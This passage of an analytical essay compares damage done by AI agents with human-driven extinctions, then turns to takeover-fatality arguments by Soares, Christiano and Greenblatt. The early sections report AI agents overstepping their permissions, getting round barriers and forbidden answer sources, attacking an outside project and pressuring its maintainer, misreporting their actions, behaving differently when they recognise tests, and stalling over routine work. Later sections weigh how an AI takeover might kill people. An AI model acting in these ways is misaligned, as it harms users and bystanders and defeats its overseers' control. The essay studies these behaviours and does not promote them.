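Arbitrary choice is the hardest route to identify, because you have to know that the agent had an equally good plan that would have done no damage. The best candidates come from *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated email, calendar and document services. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a one-time mailbox cleanup and created more than 23 permanent filters that would also sort future mail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to lock down sensitive files and also removed public access from a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose. The Chinese model GLM-5 removed a protected user from an engineering channel without checking whether that person was on leave.

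None of these changes got the agent anything it needed, but they may not have been arbitrary. If Opus thought the user wanted the mailbox kept tidy from then on, the filters served its goal directly. If Sonnet mistook the draft for a sensitive file, it made an error rather than an arbitrary choice between equally good options. The agent's actions alone don't show which explanation is right, though its written reasoning sometimes does.

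The main cases sort roughly as follows:

| Case | Likeliest route | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Running up costs on computing infrastructure | Consumption | Whether a cheaper plan would have worked as well |
| Force-pushing over other people's changes | Obstacle | Little doubt |
| Rewriting a deployment safeguard | Obstacle | Little doubt |
| Deleting stored state broadly | Obstacle for some files, by-product for others | Which files blocked the task |
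| Losing unsaved work on machine 6 | By-product of a mistake | Little doubt |
| Permanent filters for a one-time cleanup | Arbitrary choice or a misread request | What the agent thought the user wanted |
| Making a public blog draft private | Arbitrary choice or a mistake | Whether the agent knew the draft was meant to be public |
| Wiping a drive or home directory | Unclear | What the command was for |

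The first row refers to 48 failures in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* in which agents managing infrastructure cost their users money because they gave too little attention to spending. These failures are the only clear sign of consumption in these records. The drives and home directories are the most dramatic losses but among the least informative, because an agent might wipe a drive to free space, to clear a fault or because of a mistyped path.

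### Successive models

OpenAI's tests from 2026 do not clearly show side effects either increasing or decreasing as models become more capable. One might expect an increase if strong optimization overwrites the rest of the world by default, but side effects should decrease if they come mainly from the models' ignorance.

The GPT-5.6 family, released in July, consists of Sol, a cheaper model called Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI gave the models tasks in which it had planted a user's own changes and data where the model might overwrite them. A score of 1 would mean that the model never did:

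| | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the user's data alone | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Left it alone and completed the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Within the new family, the more capable models did less damage. But Sol overwrote data in 17% of cases, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol was slightly better at the work itself, since 53% of its careful attempts were also correct, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5 (the second row divided by the first). OpenAI had used extra cautious instructions with earlier models and replaced them with training for GPT-5.6, which may explain some of the difference.

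The tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* put models in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, project management and sales. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and included similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe way to finish it. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes:

| | Luna | Terra | Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any improper outcome | 19.7 | 13.5 | 18.8 | 3.4 |
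| Unauthorized transaction | 33.5 | 24.6 | 38.0 | 6.8 |
| Weakened security | 7.3 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Any improper outcome, with a written confirmation policy | 7.2 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Destruction was rare for every model. The models were much more likely to buy something or send information without permission. Greater capability didn't help here within the GPT-5.6 family, where Sol, the flagship, did about as badly as Luna and worse than Terra. The results of the two tests may differ because a model that overwrites a colleague's edits has usually lost track of them, which a more skilful model can avoid, whereas even a skilful model can make an unauthorized purchase.

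Astra's overall rate was 82% lower than Sol's. OpenAI's separate September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported an 89% reduction on an internal test of computer use and said that Astra caused unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The last two figures imply that Fable 5.1 caused such outcomes a little under half as often as Sol.

Deliberately awkward tests exaggerate how often things go wrong in ordinary work. To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model redo the last step while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. An automatic monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, about once in 740 tasks and once in 1,600. Despite this overall improvement,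 the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

The trend across releases is uneven. In a similar simulation, Sol had already taken seriously improper actions more often than GPT-5.5. After Astra improved, OpenAI dropped a planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, the model sometimes continued without asking permission and inaccurately described what it had done.

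In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two models with better results on demanding tasks. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes their system card, which reports that both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that measure work as an agent. Alignment tests check whether a model acts as people intend. However, both models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests.

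A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In the coding simulation, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test recognition therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, although a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it.

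### Skill, persistence and training

Astra is more capable than Sol, and OpenAI also trained it to be careful before taking consequential actions, so comparing the two can't show which difference made Astra safer. The confirmation policy in the last row of the workplace table allows a cleaner comparison, because it changes a model's instructions but not its abilities. It lists actions for which the model must stop and get the user's approval. With the policy, Sol's rate of improper outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% and its rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero, so Sol already had the skill to avoid much of the damage.

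Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) also distinguish skill from restraint, this time in small models. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, they built a simulated office where an agent manages contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. They call an action destructive if nobody can undo it, which includes sending an email, because the recipient may already have read it. They instructed the agent to ask before any irreversible action, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model, deleted or sent something without asking 94 times on one set of test tasks.

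Kovalenko and Redchych then trained the model on examples of good behaviour. Its success rate on familiar kinds of office task rose from 53% to 99%, and it learned to ask first when using the tools it had practised with. They also tested it in an online shop with tools it had never seen, where the skill it had learned carried over better than the restraint. Its success rate still rose, from 74% to 83%, and it still worked efficiently, but it lost much of its habit of asking first, apparently because it had linked that habit to the names of particular tools.

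Persistence is a third factor, and it can make a more capable agent more harmful. An agent that gives up at the first error message will never get around a safeguard. OpenAI suspects that Sol overstepped more than GPT-5.5 partly because it was more persistent, and saw stronger effects when instructions emphasized persistence. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent and keeping it from acting without authorization.

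Another test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* measures this directly. It starts just after a model has met a barrier, such as a message denying it access to a file, and records whether the model respects the barrier or looks for a way around it to finish the task. Sol looked for a way around in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. OpenAI created the test after training Astra, so Astra can't have practised on it. Its restraint evidently carried over to some new situations, though most of these involved low stakes.

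Too much caution can also keep an agent from acting. In *ClawsBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberated so long that it failed to act in 6.8% of its runs in one setup, even though the tasks were routine. Similarly, the SafeLife agents with a heavy penalty for side effects stopped moving.

### Outsiders who stood in the way

In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The maintainer was an outsider who mattered to the task only because the model's plan depended on getting past them. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less but more often described the situation as a test.

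The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations of a similar situation. OpenAI's system card says that Astra attacked simulated outside projects in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. Mint reports that Astra was more likely to carry out such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, although it had done much better than Sol in the workplace tests. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

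Another OpenAI test had the opposite result. OpenAI gave models extremely hard security problems and placed an easier but forbidden source of the answer nearby. Sol tried to use the forbidden source in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, even though it solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately. Both tests involved difficult tasks with outsiders or outside systems in reach, so Astra's restraint seems to depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

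### How far these agents resemble strong optimizers

Developers worked hard to achieve the low rates in the newest tests, so those rates don't show that strong optimization is harmless. The failures also don't show what a pure maximizer would do. A maximizer would not abandon a routine task out of caution, and the confirmation policy would restrain it only if breaking the policy lowered its score. The agents also learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people mostly don't do things like wipe a drive to fix a bug.

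These agents differ most from strong optimizers in what they need. Fixing a bug takes some computing time, a little storage and permission to edit a few files. In the Bit Universe, an agent with no 0s to set had no reason to burn anything in the region it ignored, and most office tasks are close to that case. If the competition reply is right, agents doing these tasks should consume little, and they did. We can learn from them how obstacles and carelessness lead to damage, but not how much an optimizer would take if it had a use for almost everything around it.

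## The human record: how other species were lost

People have a use for far more of their surroundings than an agent fixing a bug does. They are also the most capable optimizers with a long record, so the fate of other species is a natural test of the two views. A beetle that no farmer has heard of is nearly an unconstrained feature. If the competition reply is right, such a species should disappear only where people wanted its land or body, or wanted to get rid of it.

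### Ranking the causes

Biologists usually group the direct causes of biodiversity loss into five categories. IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, ranked them in its 2019 global assessment. Changes in the use of land and sea came first, followed by direct exploitation (mostly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade), climate change, pollution, and invasive species, which people bring to places where they don't naturally occur.

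In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) used the evidence behind that assessment to rank the causes statistically. They included only studies that compared at least two causes, so that a cause wouldn't rank highly just because researchers had studied it more. Their search found 45,162 studies, of which they read 575 in full and used 163. Most of these didn't consider damage before 1970. They compared the causes within each study in pairs, scoring the more damaging one 1 and the other 0, or both 0.5 for a tie, and gave global comparisons 15 times the weight of local ones.

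Land and sea use again ranked first and exploitation second, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Both ranked significantly above climate change and invasive species, while pollution moved up to third. At sea, exploitation ranked first and climate change second. Nearly 30% of the comparisons between drivers contradicted the overall ranking.

The answer also depends on what one measures. Climate change ranked last among the causes of changes in the populations of individual species, but first among the causes of changes in the mix of species that live together.

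In a newer synthesis, published in *Nature* in 2025, François Keck and colleagues compared disturbed ecosystems with similar, less disturbed ones. The University of Zurich announced that all five causes strongly affected every group of organisms. According to African Elephant Journal's *Human impact on nature is putting biodiversity under massive pressure*, pollution and habitat destruction did the most immediate damage to local biodiversity. This matters for the competition reply because people rarely pollute a river to get something from its fish.

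### From causes to routes

The five causes match the routes only roughly:

| Cause | Main route | Cases that fit another route |
|---|---|---|
| Land and sea use | Consumption | Species lost from land that nobody took |
| Direct exploitation | Consumption | Unwanted animals caught in nets; predators killed to protect livestock |
| Pollution | By-product | Poisons aimed at pests |
| Climate change | By-product | Few |
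| Invasive species | By-product | Animals brought deliberately for food |

Habitat loss is usually competition. A farmer who clears a wood for its soil takes land that beetles live on. But if roads cut the rest of the wood into small patches, a species may die out, as a by-product, in patches that nobody built on or farmed. Fish can be harmed in both ways. A dam takes water they need, while soil washing off a ploughed field can smother their eggs without the farmer gaining anything.

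People sometimes hunt a species to remove an obstacle rather than to obtain a resource. Farmers in Tasmania blamed the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, for killing their sheep. The people who killed thylacines had little use for the animals themselves, but the government paid bounties for more than 2,000 of them between 1888 and 1909. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936.

Invasive species are the most interesting case because native species compete with them, not with people. Rats from ships ate the eggs and young of native animals, though the sailors had no use for those animals and no need to get rid of them. Goats are a less clear case because settlers brought them for meat. The goats ate native plants, so the plants were lost partly because people were consuming them indirectly.

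Arbitrary choices hardly appear in the record, because few people write down the options they rejected. To identify one, we would need to know that a builder had two equally good sites and happened to pick the one with the rare orchid.

### How much was by-product?

The ranking can't be converted into shares of the damage. If land use ranked above pollution in every comparison, it might have done ten times as much harm or only slightly more. Counts of species are more useful here, although they have their own problems.

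Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona studied 912 plant and animal species that went extinct over the past 500 years. Stolte's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (2025) reports that most lived only on islands, where invasive species were the most common cause of extinction. On continents, the leading cause was habitat loss. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) puts the island share at nearly two thirds and adds that three quarters of the continental extinctions happened in rivers and lakes.

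According to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*, islands make up 6.7% of the Earth's land but account for about 70% of documented extinctions since 1500. If people had caused most extinctions simply by taking land, we might expect more of them on the continents, where most of the farmland is. But the pattern isn't conclusive, because a species confined to one small island is easy to wipe out by any means, including clearing its forest.

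Invasive species appear to be a less dominant cause of extinction in a study of 981 extinct species described by the website Artensterben. The study linked 338 of them (34%) to invasive species, but treated invasive species as the main cause for only 84 (9%).

For plants that are still alive but in trouble, *Where have all the flowers gone?* counts the primary cause of decline for each species on the official US and Canadian lists:

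| Primary cause | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Non-native species | 407 | 40 |
| Habitat alteration | 240 | 70 |
| Development | 217 | 46 |

Among these three causes, non-native species account for 47% of the American plants and 26% of the Canadian ones.

Invasive species alone therefore account for between a tenth and a half of the losses, depending on the count. Pollution and climate change raise the share caused by by-products, while goats and pigs lower it because people introduced them deliberately. A reasonable guess is that by-products caused between a quarter and a half of the losses and competition most of the rest. No one can separate the two exactly, because many species face both. *Impact of multiple small and persistent threats on extinction risk* notes that more than 80% of species on the international Red List of threatened species face more than one human threat.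 For example, a bird that has lost half its forest to farms may then lose its last nests to rats.

The share also changes over time. Saban and Wiens found that extinction rates in several large groups peaked about a century ago. According to Mongabay, extinctions from overharvesting and invasive species have declined, while those from habitat loss have increased. Most threatened species today live on the mainland and face habitat destruction. So the threat from competition for land has grown, while accidental damage from ships' rats and stray goats has declined.

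Even a quarter is too much for the narrow version of the competition reply to be right. But the overwriting claim also fits the record poorly, because people have transformed much of the planet without wiping out most of the species they ignored. Saban and Wiens's data cover almost two million species and include 912 extinctions, or about one in 2,000.

That figure understates the harm humans have done to other species. Biologists have formally assessed only about 7.5% of known species, so many extinctions may have gone unnoticed. A species can also lose most of its range or population long before it dies out. In Keck's synthesis, human pressure had reduced local diversity by about 20% on average, and IPBES estimated in 2019 that a million species were at risk of extinction.

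### Ozone and tortoises

The thinning of the ozone layer is perhaps the clearest example of a large by-product in human history. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that damages living cells. During the twentieth century, manufacturers put chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs are stable enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

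Nobody had a use for that ozone, and it wasn't in anyone's way. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to limit CFC production under the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out nearly all production of the chemicals it covers, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. People still have refrigerators and spray cans, because manufacturers found substitutes that cost little compared with the harm avoided.

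The damage to the ozone layer shows that an optimizer can harm something vast that it doesn't compete for, and that it may have to give up little to stop. But people had a selfish reason to act, because more ultraviolet light means more skin cancer. An AI that didn't need the ozone layer wouldn't have that reason.

Hardly anyone's health or income depends on the tortoises of Pinzón, in the Galápagos, so they are a better test of whether people care about a species for its own sake. UC Santa Cruz (2016) reports that no hatchlings survived in the wild for 150 years because invasive rats ate them. After conservationists removed the rats, young tortoises began to survive again.

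Such successes are fairly common. In 2024, Penny Langhammer and colleagues reviewed 665 trials of conservation measures and found that about two thirds had either improved biodiversity or slowed its decline. Removing invasive species was among the most effective measures.

Carbon dioxide is harder to stop than some other by-products, because it comes from burning the fuels that supply most of the world's energy, and some of the alternatives take up land. Jaureguiberry and colleagues warn that growing crops for fuel on a large scale, which would reduce emissions by consuming more land, would probably harm biodiversity overall, even after counting the benefit of a cooler climate.

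### Horses and cows

Domestic animals raise the separate question of what happens to something useful when it is no longer needed. In 1920 American farms had about 25 million horses and mules. By 1960, after cars and trucks had replaced them for transport and tractors for ploughing, only about 3 million were left. Owners stopped breeding them, sent many to slaughter and used the land that had grown their feed for other things, though no one set out to exterminate horses.

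Soares cites the horse in *But why would the AI kill us?* to show that being useful to a stronger party is only temporary protection. He writes that the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them around. A defender of the competition reply can accept all this, since horses eat a lot and their feed takes up land. But unlike wild species, horses reached 25 million only because people bred and fed them, so most of the decline reversed an earlier increase. A wild trout feeds itself, so an optimizer that merely loses interest in it leaves it no worse off.

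Cows seem to be an exception, because people could kill them all and don't. Soares answers that people aren't yet skilled enough to take a cow apart and make something more useful out of the pieces. He thinks the number of cows might also collapse if laboratories learn to grow good meat cheaply. On this view, cows are safe because people lack technology that a more capable optimizer would have.

The history of cattle supports part of this. Because cattle are useful, people have kept them in enormous numbers and bred them to suit human needs. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627 after centuries of hunting and the loss of its habitat to farming. Soares suspects that even well-meant preservation could alter what it preserves. People who decided to protect nature might also redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, and an AI that cared slightly about people might likewise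 keep an altered version of them.

But skill can't be the whole explanation, because people also spare things they have no use for. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that most societies would give up far more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity) for goals such as preserving the environment. The surviving horses fit this answer better than the cows. A pet horse costs its owner far more than it earns, and the owner pays because they like it.

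### Where people differ from a single optimizer

People care about some wild species, so the human record is milder than that of an optimizer with no such concern would be. People removed rats from Pinzón, for example, which an indifferent optimizer would not have done. Stolte reports that Wiens attributes part of the fall in extinction rates to conservation work. But Mongabay's article also gives a less comforting explanation, that people had already reached the most vulnerable places.

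People also have many different goals and often fail to coordinate. If one fishing crew leaves a fish to breed, another crew may catch it. Jaureguiberry and colleagues point out that many marine animals cross several jurisdictions, and that the average marine reserve is smaller than the range of most species. A single optimizer that wanted fish for the next thousand years would have a reason to ration them, so it would probably exhaust a renewable resource more slowly than the human record suggests. That reason would not extend to the turtles that drown in its nets, unless it also wanted turtles.

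Greater skill could reduce some by-products even without any concern for wildlife. Rats ate the sailors' stores as well as the islands' birds, so a crew that knew how to keep them off the ship would have done so for its own benefit. The AI has no such reason to prevent the warm water that kills the trout below the plateau, because it loses nothing by it. Greater skill can also remove protection that wildlife already has. Farmers tolerate wild bees, and sometimes plant flowers for them, partly because nothing else pollinates their crops as cheaply. If a machine could do the job for less, farmers would have one less reason to keep their hedgerows.

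## What it would cost a very capable AI to leave the rest alone

Farmers who keep a hedgerow benefit from its bees, but a very capable AI might get nothing in return for leaving people and wildlife alone. Its choice could therefore depend on how much it had to give up. Writers on AI risk mostly agree that this would be very little, but they disagree about whether an AI would have any reason to give it up.

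### The case that an indifferent AI would kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares starts from Yudkowsky's remark that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". An AI could also burn living things for fuel to launch its space probes a little earlier. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an earlier launch would let the AI get to some it would otherwise miss.

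Tipler expected AIs to leave Earth because the Sun and the asteroids offer far more than its forests. Soares answers, as in his paper with Benson-Tilsen, that an AI can harvest both as long as the forests yield more energy than it takes to collect them. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare the AI to people clearing land where chimpanzees live. People already have plenty of space, but they can keep it and take the chimpanzees' land too.

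An AI could also kill everything on Earth without touching the planet. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze.

Soares's other main reason, which Bensinger also gives, is that people could build a rival AI. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone forever. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that an AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using an amount of energy that isn't large compared with what the person's body needs. Another commenter suggested that the AI could just confiscate the computer chips. Both replies are convincing for an AI in full control, but an AI that had only just pulled ahead might not have guards to spare.

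All of this assumes that the AI is completely indifferent to people. Soares says so in the essay, and he added a note at the top to stress it after readers objected. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would tend to die "as a side effect" of an AI using the world's resources for its own ends. He treats whether an AI would be indifferent as a separate question, and he thinks that giving it even slight concern for people is almost as hard as aligning it fully. In a question session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that a very tiny amount of concern would be enough to spare humanity, but he sees no easier way to achieve that than to align the AI fully.

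### Leaving a gap for sunlight

In 2024 Yudkowsky took up a popular argument that superintelligences would ignore Earth because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he works out what they would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and orbits 149.6 million km from the Sun, so its share of the Sun's output is

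πr² ÷ 4πd² = (6,371)² ÷ (4 × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or a little less than one part in two billion. The same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with about $170 billion, comes to $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

Some readers objected to the comparison because Arnault has given large sums to charity, and because he couldn't give $77 to everyone without spending most of his fortune, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to leave in sunlight. Yudkowsky explains in an addendum that his point is narrower. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would. Likewise, the solar system is large enough that an AI could spare Earth and give up little, but that doesn't give it a reason to do so.

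Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to be able to buy the sunlight either. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, but the proof assumes that both countries continue to exist. Suppose people could use Earth's sunlight to make goods worth 100 to the AI, and the AI could use it to make goods worth 1,000. People could never offer the AI enough to keep the sunlight. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares generalize that for almost any problem an AI might have, people aren't the most efficient solution.

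Sparing Earth would lose the AI at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and keeping the loss that low would take careful engineering. The Sun is much wider than Earth, so some of the light that reaches Earth comes in at a slant from the Sun's edges. If the collectors were as far out as Mercury, they would need a gap about 860,000 km wide to let all of that light through. The gap would also let through a lot of light that misses Earth, bringing the loss to about 14 millionths of the Sun's output. Collectors at that distance also circle the Sun in 88 days, much faster than Earth does, so the AI would have to steer them around the gap or leave a whole band empty. The empty band would raise the loss to about 0.7%. The AI could recover nearly all of the light that misses Earth by putting more collectors beyond Earth.

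### Christiano's reply

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. But he thought Soares's essay gave no quantities and so did a poor job of explaining why the chance isn't more like 1%.

He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping Earth fit for people would delay the AI's industry, probably by closer to a month than a year. The energy in the biosphere might speed the AI up slightly, but he considers that negligible compared with the month's delay. He thinks people are in much more danger from the by-products of rapid industrial growth than from a Dyson sphere.

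If sparing humans would take so little of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would decide whether it spared them. Christiano sees many ways an AI could end up caring slightly about the civilization that created it, and knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that rules this out. He points out that human societies give up much more than a trillionth of their resources for all sorts of causes.

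He considers three other causes of mass death more likely than pure indifference:

- AIs at war with one another may need to grow fast or seize resources from people in order to win. He thinks this is the likeliest cause.
- A fairly weak AI may kill many people during its takeover, for example by carrying out threats.
- An AI may want something that people's survival would interfere with, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

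Soares replied that he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would keep any fight over resources short. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But if the AI replaced people with an improved imitation, he would still count that as killing them. The two men agree that a completely indifferent AI would probably kill everyone, but disagree about how likely complete indifference is and whether slight concern would protect the people alive now.

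### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses similar reasoning to estimate how many people would die if AIs whose goals go badly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. In that case, he expects about 50% of people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so his reasoning is more useful than his estimates.

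| Cause | Deaths short of extinction or including it | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill or drastically alter people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

The three chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die, so the average share of people who die is

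0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. But he puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85%, and the chance that a small motive isn't enough at 20%. People would then survive the expansion in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of cases, and further adjustments bring the figure to about 75%. The motive could be the AI's own concern for people, or it could come from trade, for instance if the AI expected to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping people alive.

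The result depends heavily on that 85%, which is the hardest number to support. One reader accepted the argument's structure but put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If we use 15%, people survive the expansion in only 12% of cases.

Greenblatt lists three exceptions in which a small concern would not be enough:

- The AI is impatient, so that even a month's delay costs it a lot.
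- Several AIs are racing to expand and can't agree to slow down.
- The AI makes a mistake or never gets round to acting on such a minor concern. People are bad at this too. A builder may mildly prefer that the snails on a building site survive, and still not move them.

Even where a small concern is enough to protect people, it may not protect anything else. An AI could care enough to save the villagers below the plateau but not the trout. Greenblatt thinks an AI could keep everyone alive in shelters while it boiled the oceans. Preserving Earth would take more, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take around a trillionth. Yudkowsky's figures suggest how large the gap between sustaining people and preserving Earth could be. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts,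 while Earth receives more than 200,000 times as much power in sunlight.

### What a slight concern has to outweigh

A patient AI loses very little by waiting a month, because the universe changes slowly. Suppose the AI can reach 20 billion galaxies, and the expansion of the universe puts one in 5 billion of them out of reach each year. In a month it loses one in 60 billion, or a third of a galaxy.

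Whether that loss is small enough for the AI to accept depends on the form its concern for people takes. Christiano measures concern as a share of resources. If an AI sets aside one part in a billion of its resources for people's benefit, however rich it becomes, that share is 60 times what it would lose from the month's delay.

An AI that cares slightly about people would spare them if it set aside a share of its resources for them, but it might instead put a fixed value on each life and each star. In an example from one of Greenblatt's readers, the AI loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Sparing 8 billion people is then worth as much as 8 million stars, or 8 billion points. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, waiting a month and losing a third of a galaxy would lose the AI about 33 trillion points, so it would refuse to wait. It would have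 to care about people roughly 4,000 times as much to wait.

Impatience increases the AI's loss by an even larger factor. If an AI values everything 5% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the total value it hopes for by about 0.4%, some 250 million times the patient AI's loss from the same delay. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs have less to gain from a takeover, since it takes time, and might be more willing to make deals with people instead.

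An AI can also lose more by protecting people if it has rivals. *The industrial explosion*, a forum essay, tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology and plenty of AI labour. Suppose two equally large AIs are both doubling their industry every year, and one pauses for a month to protect people. The other ends up 6% larger, and the careful AI's share of the total falls from 50% to 48.6%. If industry doubles every month instead, its share falls to a third, and a gap that large might make it lose everything in a war.

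The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, and would then again lose almost nothing by leaving the rest alone. But AIs that can make such an agreement can also agree to divide Earth between them. One of Soares's readers remarked that they might forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

### Waste heat

Of the by-products of industrial growth, heat has the limits that are easiest to calculate. Nearly all the energy that machines use on Earth ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. People now use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 6,100 times as much, so human waste heat directly warms the planet as a whole by only about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases have a much larger effect because they slow the escape of heat.

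A planet warms until it radiates as much power as it takes in. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so

T = (P ÷ σA)^¼,

where P is the total power in watts, A is Earth's surface area (5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres) and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. With sunlight alone, T is about 255 kelvin (K), or −18°C. If waste heat equals the absorbed sunlight, P doubles and T rises by a factor of 2^¼, or 1.189, to about 303 K.

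| Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Radiating temperature | Time to get there at 1% growth a year | Time to get there if energy use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61 | 255.6 K | 410 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 610 | 261 K | 640 years | 9 years |
| 100% | 6,100 | 303 K | 880 years | 13 years |

These are the temperatures at which Earth radiates into space. The surface is warmer, averaging about 288 K (15°C), because the atmosphere traps heat. If the surface warmed by the same 48 degrees as the radiating temperature, it would average 63°C. The actual average would probably be much higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

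The astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam reach a similar timescale with more detailed models in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024). According to Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero*, they find that energy use growing at 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, even without carbon emissions.

The source of the energy still matters, because sunlight that lands on Earth mostly turns into heat anyway. Solar panels add heat only by absorbing light that the planet would have reflected. Even if Earth reflected nothing, its radiating temperature would be only about 279 K. To double the heat, an AI would need another source, such as nuclear fusion or power beamed from space. Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots* reports that Yudkowsky has described people being cooked by the heat from fusion plants and computing centres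 that expand without limit.

Killing people would free almost none of Earth's cooling capacity, since all human bodies together give off less than one terawatt, so their deaths look like a by-product of the AI's activity. Keeping people alive would still limit how much machinery the AI could run, because it would have to hold the temperature down. It could run about 1,200 terawatts of machinery on Earth if it limited its waste heat to 1% of absorbed sunlight, and 100 times as much if it let Earth's radiating temperature reach 303 K.

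Whether this counts as competition depends on how much machinery the AI wants. An AI that needed only 12,000 terawatts would warm the planet by about 6 degrees, enough to do terrible damage to people and wildlife, while its machines ran perfectly well. It would have cooling capacity to spare, so the damage would be a by-product, like the death of the trout in warm water. But an AI with an unbounded goal, such as doing as much computing as possible, would keep adding machines until the heat began to harm them. It would then be competing with people for cooling capacity, a resource in the broad sense, because every degree it gave up for their sake would mean running fewer machines.

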